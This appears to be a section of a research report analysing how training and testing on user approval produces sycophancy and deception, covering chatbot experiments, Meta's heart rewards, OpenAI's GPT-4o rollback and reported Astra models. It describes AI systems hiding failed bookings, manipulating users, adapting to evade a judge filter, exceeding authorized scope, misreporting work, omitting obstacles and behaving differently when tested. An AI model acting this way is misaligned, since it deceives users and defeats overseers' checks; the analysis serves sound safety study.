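A guardrail that averages over all users would have trouble detecting this. If bad advice lowers the well-being of 2% of users by ten points on some scale, the overall average falls by only 0.2 points. Detecting that drop takes about 2,500 times as many people as detecting a ten-point fall in the average. Satisfaction surveys would not reveal the harm either, because these users are pleased with the advice.

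The settings exaggerate the danger in some respects. The booking system always failed, and in the advice setting, a harmful choice always led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

### Adding safety data

The researchers first added examples from two public collections of safer and less safe answers to the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, they reduced harm only slightly in some settings and did little in the therapy setting.

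The safety data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. In one toxicity test, a model gets 25 attempts to complete each of 400 sentences. Before any training, the chatbot wrote at least one toxic completion for 12% of the sentences. After training in the therapy setting with added safety data, the figure was 4%, although the chatbot still encouraged harmful habits. A developer who relied on that test would have thought the training had made the chatbot safer.

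The chatbot had probably learned to behave well on questions like those in the safety data and badly with the users who rewarded it. The version trained with 2% exploitable users also went undetected, with a toxicity score of 10%. A test that included those users' notes might have caught it, but the developer would have needed to know which notes mattered.

Reading the chatbot's written reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice there by saying it was for the user's own good.

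### Removing conversations that a judge flags

Williams and colleagues next had GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a plain question about harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff of two. In another version, they used the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and using the strict scale together with the negative examples didn't give the benefits of both.

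In therapy and politics, the judge detected and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned some of the harmful behavior. In booking and advice, the judge missed much of the harm, so harmful conversations stayed in the training data.

The booking result surprised the researchers because the judge could see the booking system's error messages, which users couldn't, and its instructions described hiding an error as deceptive. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to steer people away from booking, a subtler form of manipulation. Users will eventually discover that a confirmation was false, but they may never suspect that they were steered away from booking.

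### Why a repeated filter differs from a final veto

If an editor rejects headlines without telling the writer, the next batch will contain the same mix of faults, and the editor will catch about the same share. A filter on training data, by contrast, determines what the model learns. The only misleading answers the model can learn from are those that get past the judge, so its later answers contain more of the faults that the judge misses.

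In an invented example, 1% of a model's answers initially contain a blunt falsehood, which the judge catches 90% of the time. Another 1% contain a subtle falsehood, which the judge catches 10% of the time. In each round, the model writes two answers to every question, and an answer with either kind of falsehood beats an honest one 60% of the time. The model then learns to write exactly like the winners or, with a filter, like only the winners that pass the judge. The table shows the result after 20 rounds.

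| | Blunt falsehoods | Subtle falsehoods | Share of falsehoods the judge catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Trained without a filter | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Trained with a filter | Almost none | 5% | 10% |

The filter is well worth having because it keeps falsehoods to 5% of answers instead of 46%. But the judge now misses most of the falsehoods that remain. Using it again to screen the finished model's answers reduces the share of falsehoods only from 4.6% to 4.2%, whereas a developer who tested the judge before training would have expected it to catch half of them.

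A final check is therefore more informative if it played no part in training. It might use human reviewers or compare the answers with booking records. But the check gives less protection each time the model fails and the developer adjusts the training and tries again, just as when someone works down a list of winners until one passes.

The example assumes that the model copies only what it has seen, but the therapy and politics results suggest that it can go beyond that. Suppose a judge removes any conversation that scores above five on a ten-point scale of flattery. If users prefer a four to a three, and a three to a two, the model may learn that more flattery is better and start producing conversations that score seven. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* offers such extrapolation as a possible explanation for those results. Preventing it would be hard, because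 a developer would have to look for small, consistent preferences among acceptable answers.

In that case, a final veto by the same judge would still help, because the judge can recognize a seven. It would help much less in booking and advice, where the judge couldn't identify the harm. One of the researchers similarly says, in a reply to a comment on the post, that vetoes during use would not block all the harmful behavior in every setting.

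### Meta's "love" reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. People using its Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these hearts, then used it to train a chatbot built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

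The researchers used two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, to keep the hearts from dominating. They kept the weights on these at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model learned from the best of four answers at a time, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Users then chatted with one of the three versions, chosen at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

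| Weight on love | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is convincing, but the 9.7% gain is less so because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may have written many of them. Without that assumption, the smaller gain might not be statistically significant.

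The helpfulness scores come from the reward model, not from users. The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained for hearts. The paper still claims up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% loss of helpfulness in the version that gained 28%.

Users often add a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too soon. In one example, it replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" in every message when a user's requests made no sense. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

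The goodbyes probably account for little of the gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as average, raising the share of such messages by two percentage points adds only about 2% to the total. The researchers think most of the increase came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the cheerful answers were less accurate. A user who asks whether a worrying symptom is harmless might well reward false reassurance with a heart, but we can't tell from the published results whether the chatbot learned to offer it. The goodbyes were easy to find because anyone can search for a word, but a falsehood that varied from one conversation to the next would have been much harder to spot.

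The reward model was also biased against refusals, because users seldom add a heart when the chatbot turns down a request, even when it should. The researchers tried removing such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

The rewards balanced each other less than the weights suggest, because each reward model had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model didn't score the answers that the love model was rewarding, so it could discourage early goodbyes only indirectly, through what the chatbot learned from other prompts. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights and choosing a moderate one limited the problem. This works when someone can recognize the side effects and knows when to stop.

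They also suggest using predicted hearts to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. Meta could block any new version likely to receive fewer hearts. The researchers say it should do this only alongside checks on factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety, because hearts mainly reflect a positive tone. Used alone, the rule could block a more honest chatbot for being less cheerful, much as Amazon's alleged rule on subscriptions protected its misleading sign-up page.

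For future training, Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the answer a high score. Being lovable could then no longer compensate for being unhelpful. But this condition would apply at every step of training, so the chatbot could adapt to it as it would to a filter. The helpfulness model learned from the preferences of trained annotators, so a falsehood that fooled the annotators could satisfy the condition and still be rewarded for its predicted hearts.

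## GPT-4o in April 2025: reviewers overruled by a winning test

Meta trained its chatbots for hearts as an experiment. OpenAI added a similar reward, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, when it trained an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It released the update in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

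Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem with the model, but they could only advise, and the company released it because users in an A/B test had liked it. Upworthy's editors, by contrast, could publish a different headline if they disliked the winner.

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains how the company makes these updates. Staff test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. They first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

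The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and added the thumbs ratings as a reward. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

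An invented example shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose the existing rewards put an honest answer one point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty has a β of 0.1, the best model under that penalty gives the flattering answer 0.25% of the time after one change, 12% after two and 88% after all three. OpenAI gave no weights in its account and didn't mention a KL penalty, so the real figures could be quite different.

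### Four kinds of review

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, in four ways.

| Review | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test questions on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
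| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for ways a user might do harm with the model, whereas sycophancy often puts the user at risk. OpenAI also had evaluations for deception and for hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and so no guardrail metric that might have caught the problem.

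The A/B test was a poor substitute because it counted thumbs ratings, which had also been a reward in training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on such a test even if its answers haven't improved. The test was also small. If flattery seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test on 100,000 people will include about ten such users, some of whom may be delighted with the model. Releasing it to 500 million people could harm 50,000.

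The number of versions OpenAI compared isn't in the published accounts, but even choosing the best of ten would apply only 1.4 nats of selection. Most of the pressure toward pleasing answers probably came earlier, during reinforcement learning. By the time the testers tried the model, training had made such answers common, and the testers had no specific instruction to look for them.

### How clear the warning was

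According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these impressions, but released it because users had responded well in testing. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), suggests a clearer warning. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, the version was labeled "HH" internally and was the favorite in A/B tests because people came back to it more often. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for tone, tried HH and warned that it was too sycophantic. Managers prioritized engagement and approved it anyway.

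In both accounts, the company followed the A/B test over its reviewers, but the accounts differ on what the reviewers said. Some testers may have described the fault only as a problem of tone, while others called it sycophancy. If the newspaper's version is right, better detection would not have been enough, because the company already had a specific warning and nobody with the power to act on it did.

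OpenAI calls these informal tests "vibe checks", and in this case they were the only review that indicated a problem with the model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, took them as more evidence that the AI industry runs on "vibes".

It still wasn't obvious that a vague complaint should stop a launch. Suppose one update in 20 is seriously sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of those and 20% of sound updates. Then only 16% of the updates that make testers uneasy are seriously sycophantic, so blocking launches over unease would mostly stop sound updates.

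But winning the A/B test should not have reassured anyone. If sycophantic updates win 90% of their tests and sound ones win 60%, and the testers' unease doesn't otherwise affect the result, then a win raises the 16% chance of sycophancy to 22%. Users like flattery, so their approval is mild evidence that the model flatters them. A 22% chance of a serious fault would easily justify spending a few days testing for it.

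### Return visits that favored flattery

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made daily and weekly return rates key measures of success, according to The Decoder. A similar measure had worked for Bing, but people came back more often to HH even though it was worse for them. Someone who visits a chatbot to feel understood may want to return to one that always agrees.

This makes OpenAI's first proposed remedy look doubtful. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would work if people tire of flattery after a few weeks, but if they go on enjoying it, the new measure will reward it too.

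OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

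The Decoder reports that the previous version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy. That month, Altman and other executives were already receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Like Amazon's existing sign-up page, the March version was a poor baseline, and a test comparing the two versions would have detected only the flattery added by the new one.

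The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Those cases concern the chatbot in general, so they can't show how much harm the April update did in its few days of use.

### Sycophancy and deception

Sycophancy is the pursuit of a person's approval, while deception gives someone a false belief. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit its raters' quirks so that its answers look better without being better.

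Sycophancy and deception often overlap. A chatbot that calls a hopeless business plan brilliant is sycophantic, and its user may end up with a false belief about the plan. But a chatbot can also be sycophantic without saying anything false. It can praise a brilliant plan only because praise earns a thumbs-up, or encourage someone's anger at a friend. OpenAI's list of what went wrong included fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, which can do harm even if no one believes anything untrue.

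The case is therefore strong evidence that training and testing on approval can produce sycophancy in a major product, but weaker evidence about deception. OpenAI described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous", but did not report in either of its two accounts how many false statements the model made before or after the update. The experiments on simulated thumbs-up ratings are more direct evidence about deception, because the researchers knew when a chatbot was hiding a failed booking.

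### What OpenAI promised

In its May 2 account, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as formal reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Someone would also have to explicitly approve the model's behavior before every launch.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and improving its other evaluations and A/B tests. It planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, in an "alpha" phase, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about the April update because it expected the effect to be small.

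The most important of these promises is to let testers' doubts block a launch. A new sycophancy evaluation can catch the fault OpenAI now knows about. Acting on testers' doubts could also catch faults for which nobody has written an evaluation, provided managers are willing to give up a version that users prefer.

That willingness had a downside. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, because the newer GPT-5 wasn't connecting emotionally with enough users. OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, and it brought back a warmer tone. A warm chatbot can be honest, so this didn't necessarily break OpenAI's promise to resist a winning test, but the people who made that promise were still working toward a target that such tests measure.

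### GPT-6.1 Astra

A public example of a blocked launch came nearly 17 months after the promise. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The *Wall Street Journal* had broken the news earlier that day. The model was meant to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, without human help.

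Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* cites the *Journal* as reporting that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or misreported what it had and hadn't done. The *Journal* also reported more deception than in the previous model, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These reports give neither the failure rates nor the rate that would have been acceptable.

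A false report of completed work is deception, unlike exceeding one's authority. It leaves the user with a false belief that is often hard to check, since people delegate such work to avoid doing it themselves. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore more directly relevant to deception than the GPT-4o case. However, none of the reports links Astra's faults to training on users' approval.

Jain said the new model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that reliably avoids unauthorized actions. Persistence could also encourage false reports. If graders reward work that looks finished, a report that leaves out an obstacle may score higher than one that mentions it. OpenAI has not said that this happened.

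OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name, released in early September, as the company's most aligned. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. The perfect score on OpenAI's test evidently didn't carry over to the Institute's simulations, which is a reason to have people look for faults that existing tests miss.

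### One veto under pressure

The decision shows that OpenAI can stop the launch of a leading model because of how it behaves, including how honestly it reports its work. In April 2025, by contrast, deception evaluations mostly tracked progress. The veto came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's developer conference. Anthropic launched a competing model on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

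However, this decision doesn't cleanly test OpenAI's promise to block a launch even when users preferred the new version, because none of the reports mentions an A/B test of GPT-6.1 Astra. They also don't say whether the decision rested on measurements, testers' impressions, or both. That matters because a model that fails an established evaluation is much easier to hold back than one that fails only a vibe check.

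OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and it had paused training of its most advanced models after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. Asianet Newsable reports that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The veto is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would always honor its promise, since a company that blocked launches only when regulators were watching would probably have blocked this one too.

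More useful evidence would come from the launches that went ahead. OpenAI released several models between the promise and the veto, and outsiders don't know how often testers objected to them or how managers responded. The public would see the same veto whether managers had blocked the only launch that testers seriously objected to or just one of ten.

### GPT-6.2, seven weeks later

OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base and train it with more reinforcement learning for later models, according to Asianet Newsable. The decision didn't cover the whole 6.1 family. On October 26, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra.

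On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

By then, OpenAI had a more specific test for false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) lists two tests of deceptive interactions with users, one on coding and one involving a broken search tool. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both list a test called "Blocker Deception". The name suggests that it checks whether a model admits what kept it from finishing a task.

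thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company is investigating why.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. These decisions could be consistent if GPT-6.2 Astra is much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra was and the remaining loss is small. OpenAI may also have accepted in November what it had rejected in September. It doesn't appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's results, which would help settle the question. Either way, the known decline in honest reporting did not stop the launch. If OpenAI had a non-inferiority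 margin for omitted obstacles, either the decline was within it or someone chose to accept a larger one.

Disclosing the decline is still an improvement on April 2025, when users had to discover the fault themselves. But holding back one model and then testing its successor gives a developer a second chance to pass, and later models may be harder to test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that reports its work more honestly when it recognizes a test could pass the review and still mislead its users.

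## The defenses compared on one worked example

Upworthy, YouTube, Spotify and OpenAI differed in how many variants they compared, what they measured and how often their variants misled, so it is hard to tell from these cases alone how much any one defense contributed. An invented model lets us change the defense while holding everything else fixed. Its numbers are made up for illustration.

### The model

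A company draws n variants at random from a candidate pool in which one variant in 20 is misleading. It shows each to so many people that luck no longer affects the result, then publishes the one with the highest click score. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the mean is 0 for honest variants and 1 for misleading ones, so plenty of honest variants beat the average misleading one.

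If a variant scores x, the odds that it misleads are

odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × exp(x − ½)

The fraction is the odds that a variant is misleading, 1 to 19, before anyone has seen its score. The exponential is how many times as common a score of x is among misleading variants as among honest ones. A variant that scores 0 has a 3% chance of being misleading. The chance rises to 19% at a score of 2 and 39% at 3, and passes 50% at about 3.4. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

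Testing more variants raises the winning score. If F(x) is the chance that a single variant scores below x, then the chance that all n do is F(x)ⁿ, which gives the distribution of the winning score. The third column of the table averages the chance of being misled over that distribution. The last column adds a veto that catches 90% of misleading variants.

| Variants (n) | Typical winning score | Chance that the winner misleads | With the veto |
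|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 2.0 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 50% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2 | 86% | 31% |

Normal distributions are a reasonable starting point for AI systems. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing against a reward model behaves much like using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many independent normal draws. They found the same pattern whether they kept the best of up to 8,192 answers or reweighted them by score. But they didn't divide answers into honest and misleading ones, so their results don't show whether a one-point advantage or a 5% share is realistic.

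### What the veto does

The veto in the table passes every honest variant and has a one-in-ten chance of passing each misleading one, regardless of score. The company publishes the highest-scoring variant that passes. At any given score, the odds that a passing variant is misleading are a tenth of what they would be without the veto.

The veto lowers the risk only once, however many variants the company tests, while the winning score keeps rising with more testing. A rise of ln 10, or 2.3 points, cancels the veto's effect, but a rise that large takes a lot of testing. Testing 100,000 variants with the veto carries about the same risk as testing 25 without it.

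If the company checks only the top scorer, and keeps the existing message if that variant fails, the risk of publishing a misleading variant is again limited to 10%. It happens in about 5% of tests with 1,000 variants and 9% with a million. However, with a million variants, 77% of tests would produce nothing to publish, and 37% of the variants published would be misleading.

Real vetoes also block some honest variants, so their effect depends on the ratio of the pass rates for harmful and harmless changes. A guardrail that passes 5% of harmful changes and 80% of harmless ones divides the odds that a passing change is harmful by 16. These rates are common settings for tests such as Spotify's, but they apply only if the metric responds to the harm. They also don't account for the winner's curse, which makes the variants that pass look safer than they are.

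### Delaying failure or removing its cause

Suppose misleading variants have an average advantage of a points instead of exactly one. With a veto included, the formula becomes

odds = (misleading share / honest share) × exp(a·x − a²/2) × (misleading pass rate / honest pass rate)

Editors who clean up the pool reduce the misleading share, and a veto reduces the misleading pass rate, but neither changes how the odds change with x. As long as a is positive, an editor or veto that sometimes misses misleading variants only delays failure, because enough testing will overcome it. A measure that brings a down to zero or below removes the cause of failure, because a higher score is then no longer a sign that a variant misleads.

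| Defense | n = 4 | n = 25 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 22% | 50% | 86% |
| Veto that catches 90% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 8% | 31% |
| Editors cut the misleading share to 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8% |
| New measure removes the advantage (a = 0) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| New measure, plus the 90% veto | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Misleading variants score a point lower (a = −1) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
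| KL budget equal to best-of-n's | 13% | 28% | 55% | 84% |

To cut the misleading share from 5% to 0.1%, editors would have to catch about 98% of misleading drafts. A veto that caught 98% would give the same results, because the odds are the same whether the check comes before or after the test. The workload differs, though, because an editor has to read every draft before the test, whereas someone applying a veto can start with the top scorer and stop at the first draft that passes.

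Removing the advantage keeps the risk at 5% however many variants the company tests. The veto gives a lower risk up to about 200 variants. A company that tests four headlines at a time might therefore benefit more from a careful reviewer than from a better metric, while one that uses a language model to write thousands of drafts needs the better metric. The two work well together, because the veto's tenfold reduction in risk then holds for any number of variants.

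If a better measure only halves the advantage, the winner is still misleading 20% of the time with 1,000 variants and 36% of the time with a million. Noisy click counts have a similar effect.

When misleading variants score lower than honest ones, more testing makes the winner safer. The misleading car-repair thumbnail scored lower on watch time, but only until the film star's fans stayed longer. Whether a measure removes the cause of the deception can therefore depend on what the variants contain, which writers can change.

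A company could find out which situation it is in by having people judge the accuracy of high- and low-scoring variants without seeing the scores. If the high-scoring variants that passed its checks mislead more often than the low-scoring ones, the company has only delayed the problem.

### Limits on selection

A company can also cap the number of variants it tests, which keeps the winning score from rising without changing the odds. With a cap of three, the winner is misleading 9% of the time, however many drafts the writers could have produced. But if a creator gets around the cap by running repeated tests and reaches 25 thumbnails, the rate goes back up to 22%.

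AI developers can get around a cap on the number of complete answers by choosing the best continuation for each block of text instead. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally achieves similar results with one-tenth as many candidates per block.

The best cap on the number of variants depends on how much harm a misleading message does. Suppose an honest winner adds its own score and a misleading one subtracts five points. Publishing a random variant then loses 0.25 points on average. The average result rises to a gain of about half a point with a dozen variants, then falls to a loss of 0.8 points with 1,000.

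*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar argument about much more capable AI. It studies systems with a fixed objective that depends on outcomes and doesn't quite match what people want. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence at pursuing the objective. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. To find the right amount in the headline model, a company would need to know the misleading share, the click advantage and the harm a falsehood does. A company that tracks only clicks knows none of these.

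A 10% quantilizer picks a misleading variant 18% of the time in this model, whether it ranks a thousand drafts or a million. Its guarantee allows a rate of up to 50%. Narrowing the quantilizer to the top 1% raises the actual rate to 35%. Like the cap of three, a quantilizer fixes the amount of selection, but misleading variants are still overrepresented among the high scorers.

### A KL budget of equal size

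The model also gives a simple formula for a KL penalty. The best model under the penalty reweights each variant by exp(score/β). In both groups this moves the average score up by 1/β, but the misleading group started a point higher and so gains more weight:

odds that an answer misleads = (0.05 / 0.95) × exp(1/β)

With β at 0.5, the answer misleads 28% of the time. The last row of the table uses the β at which the model's KL divergence equals that of best-of-n, which is 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The results are close to those with no defense because a KL budget of that size allows about as much selection as the test itself.

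*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a general version of this. It shows that best-of-n, with n equal to e^K, becomes close to the best model that a budget of K nats allows as answers get longer. In an example with three possible symbols, the average rewards were nearly equal even for fairly short answers. The proof assumes that the parts of an answer are independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends it to models in which each part can depend on earlier ones.

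These results have two limits. First, the difference between the methods shrinks to zero per token, but it can still be sizable over a whole answer. Second, the 2024 theorem covers typical answers. The paper only conjectures that the methods also agree on unusual ones, and a misleading answer may well be unusual.

In practice, reinforcement learning also falls short of the best model for its divergence budget. Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting its score, so a trained model that has moved 5.91 nats may have undergone less selection for clicks than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues also warn that, conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially with little divergence.

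### Misleading variants that vary more

In the model, honest and misleading variants are assumed to have equally spread-out scores, but exaggerated claims might do either very well or very badly. Suppose the new measure removes misleading variants' average advantage, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The winner is then misleading 6% of the time with four variants, 13% with 25, 55% with 1,000 and over 99% with a million. So a metric can look fair when a company compares averages and still favor misleading variants, because only the highest scores decide the winner.

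Heavier tails in both groups have the opposite effect. If the chance of exceeding a high score x shrinks like e^(−x) in each group and misleading variants keep their one-point advantage, the risk levels off at about 12.5%. If the tails shrink only as a power of x, the risk eventually falls back toward 5%, because the top score might be in the hundreds and one extra point makes little difference to a variant's chance of reaching it.

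That makes selection less harmful but nearly useless. Kwa and colleagues prove that the heavy-tail problem with KL penalties also arises when keeping only answers that score above some threshold. If the proxy's error has a heavier tail than true value and is independent of it, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the original pool, because the selected answers are just those with enormous errors.

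One remedy is to cap the score. Suppose the company in the headline model counts every score above 1.36 as 1.36 and picks at random among ties. About a tenth of the pool reaches that score, so in a large test this is the same as a 10% quantilizer, and the risk stays at 18%. Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can cause problems when extreme results matter. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of a loss.

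They also suggest that future research could try to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, which would be the AI equivalent of removing the click advantage. They don't give a method for doing this.

### Vetoes that miss the best sellers

The 90% veto works this well because it misses misleading variants at random. But whatever attracts readers to a false headline might also convince a reviewer. In the worst case, the 10% of misleading variants that the veto misses are the ones with the highest scores.

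| Which misleading variants the veto misses | n = 4 | n = 25 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 8% | 31% |
| The 10% with the highest scores | 2% | 11% | 50% | 86% |

With 1,000 variants or more, this veto doesn't change which variant wins, because it removes only misleading variants that would have lost anyway. A company that tested it on a random sample of drafts would still measure a 90% catch rate. Testing it on past winners would give a much better idea of its value.

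Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of a second veto. With a million variants, two vetoes that each catch 90% and make unrelated mistakes lower the risk from 86% to 4%. If both miss the same variants, the risk is 31%, the same as with one veto. Adding a second reviewer with the same training as the first may therefore provide little extra protection, while adding a record of lenders' refusals could provide a lot.

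Writers and models can also adapt to a veto, much as the booking chatbot adapted to its filter. If feedback teaches them which falsehoods pass, and the veto's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the risk with 1,000 variants rises from 8% to 32%. If the veto no longer catches any falsehoods, the risk returns to 50%. The risk rises even though the misleading share of the pool stays the same.

### The cases side by side

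The model gives us four things to compare across the real cases: where the defense acted, how strong the selection was, how independent the check was of the proxy, and who could overrule it. The figures for selection strength count only the variants compared in a test, unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Case | Where the defense acted | Selection strength | Independence from the proxy | Who could overrule it |
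|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy's editors | Pool and winner | About four variants from 25 drafts, 0.6 to 2.3 nats | Low, since editors also looked for influential headlines | The editors themselves |
| Newsrooms with an accuracy veto | Mostly the pool | Usually two headlines, 0.2 nats | Fairly high, but test results also shaped editors' judgment | Editors, though software published some winners without review |
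| YouTube's thumbnail tool | Measure, with a cap of three | 0.4 nats per test, with repeats allowed | Partial, because every extra click adds watch time | The creator |
| Bing's sessions per user | Measure | Not published | Fairly high, since frustrated users return less often | Extra revenue could outweigh it in a combined score |
| Spotify's guardrails | Winner | 520 home-screen tests in a year | Depends on the metric | The product team |
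| KL penalty | Measure | Set by β | High, if the reference model rarely misleads | The developer, by lowering β |
| Quantilizer | Choice from the pool | 2.3 nats for the top 10% | High, if the base can be trusted | Whoever sets q or the base |
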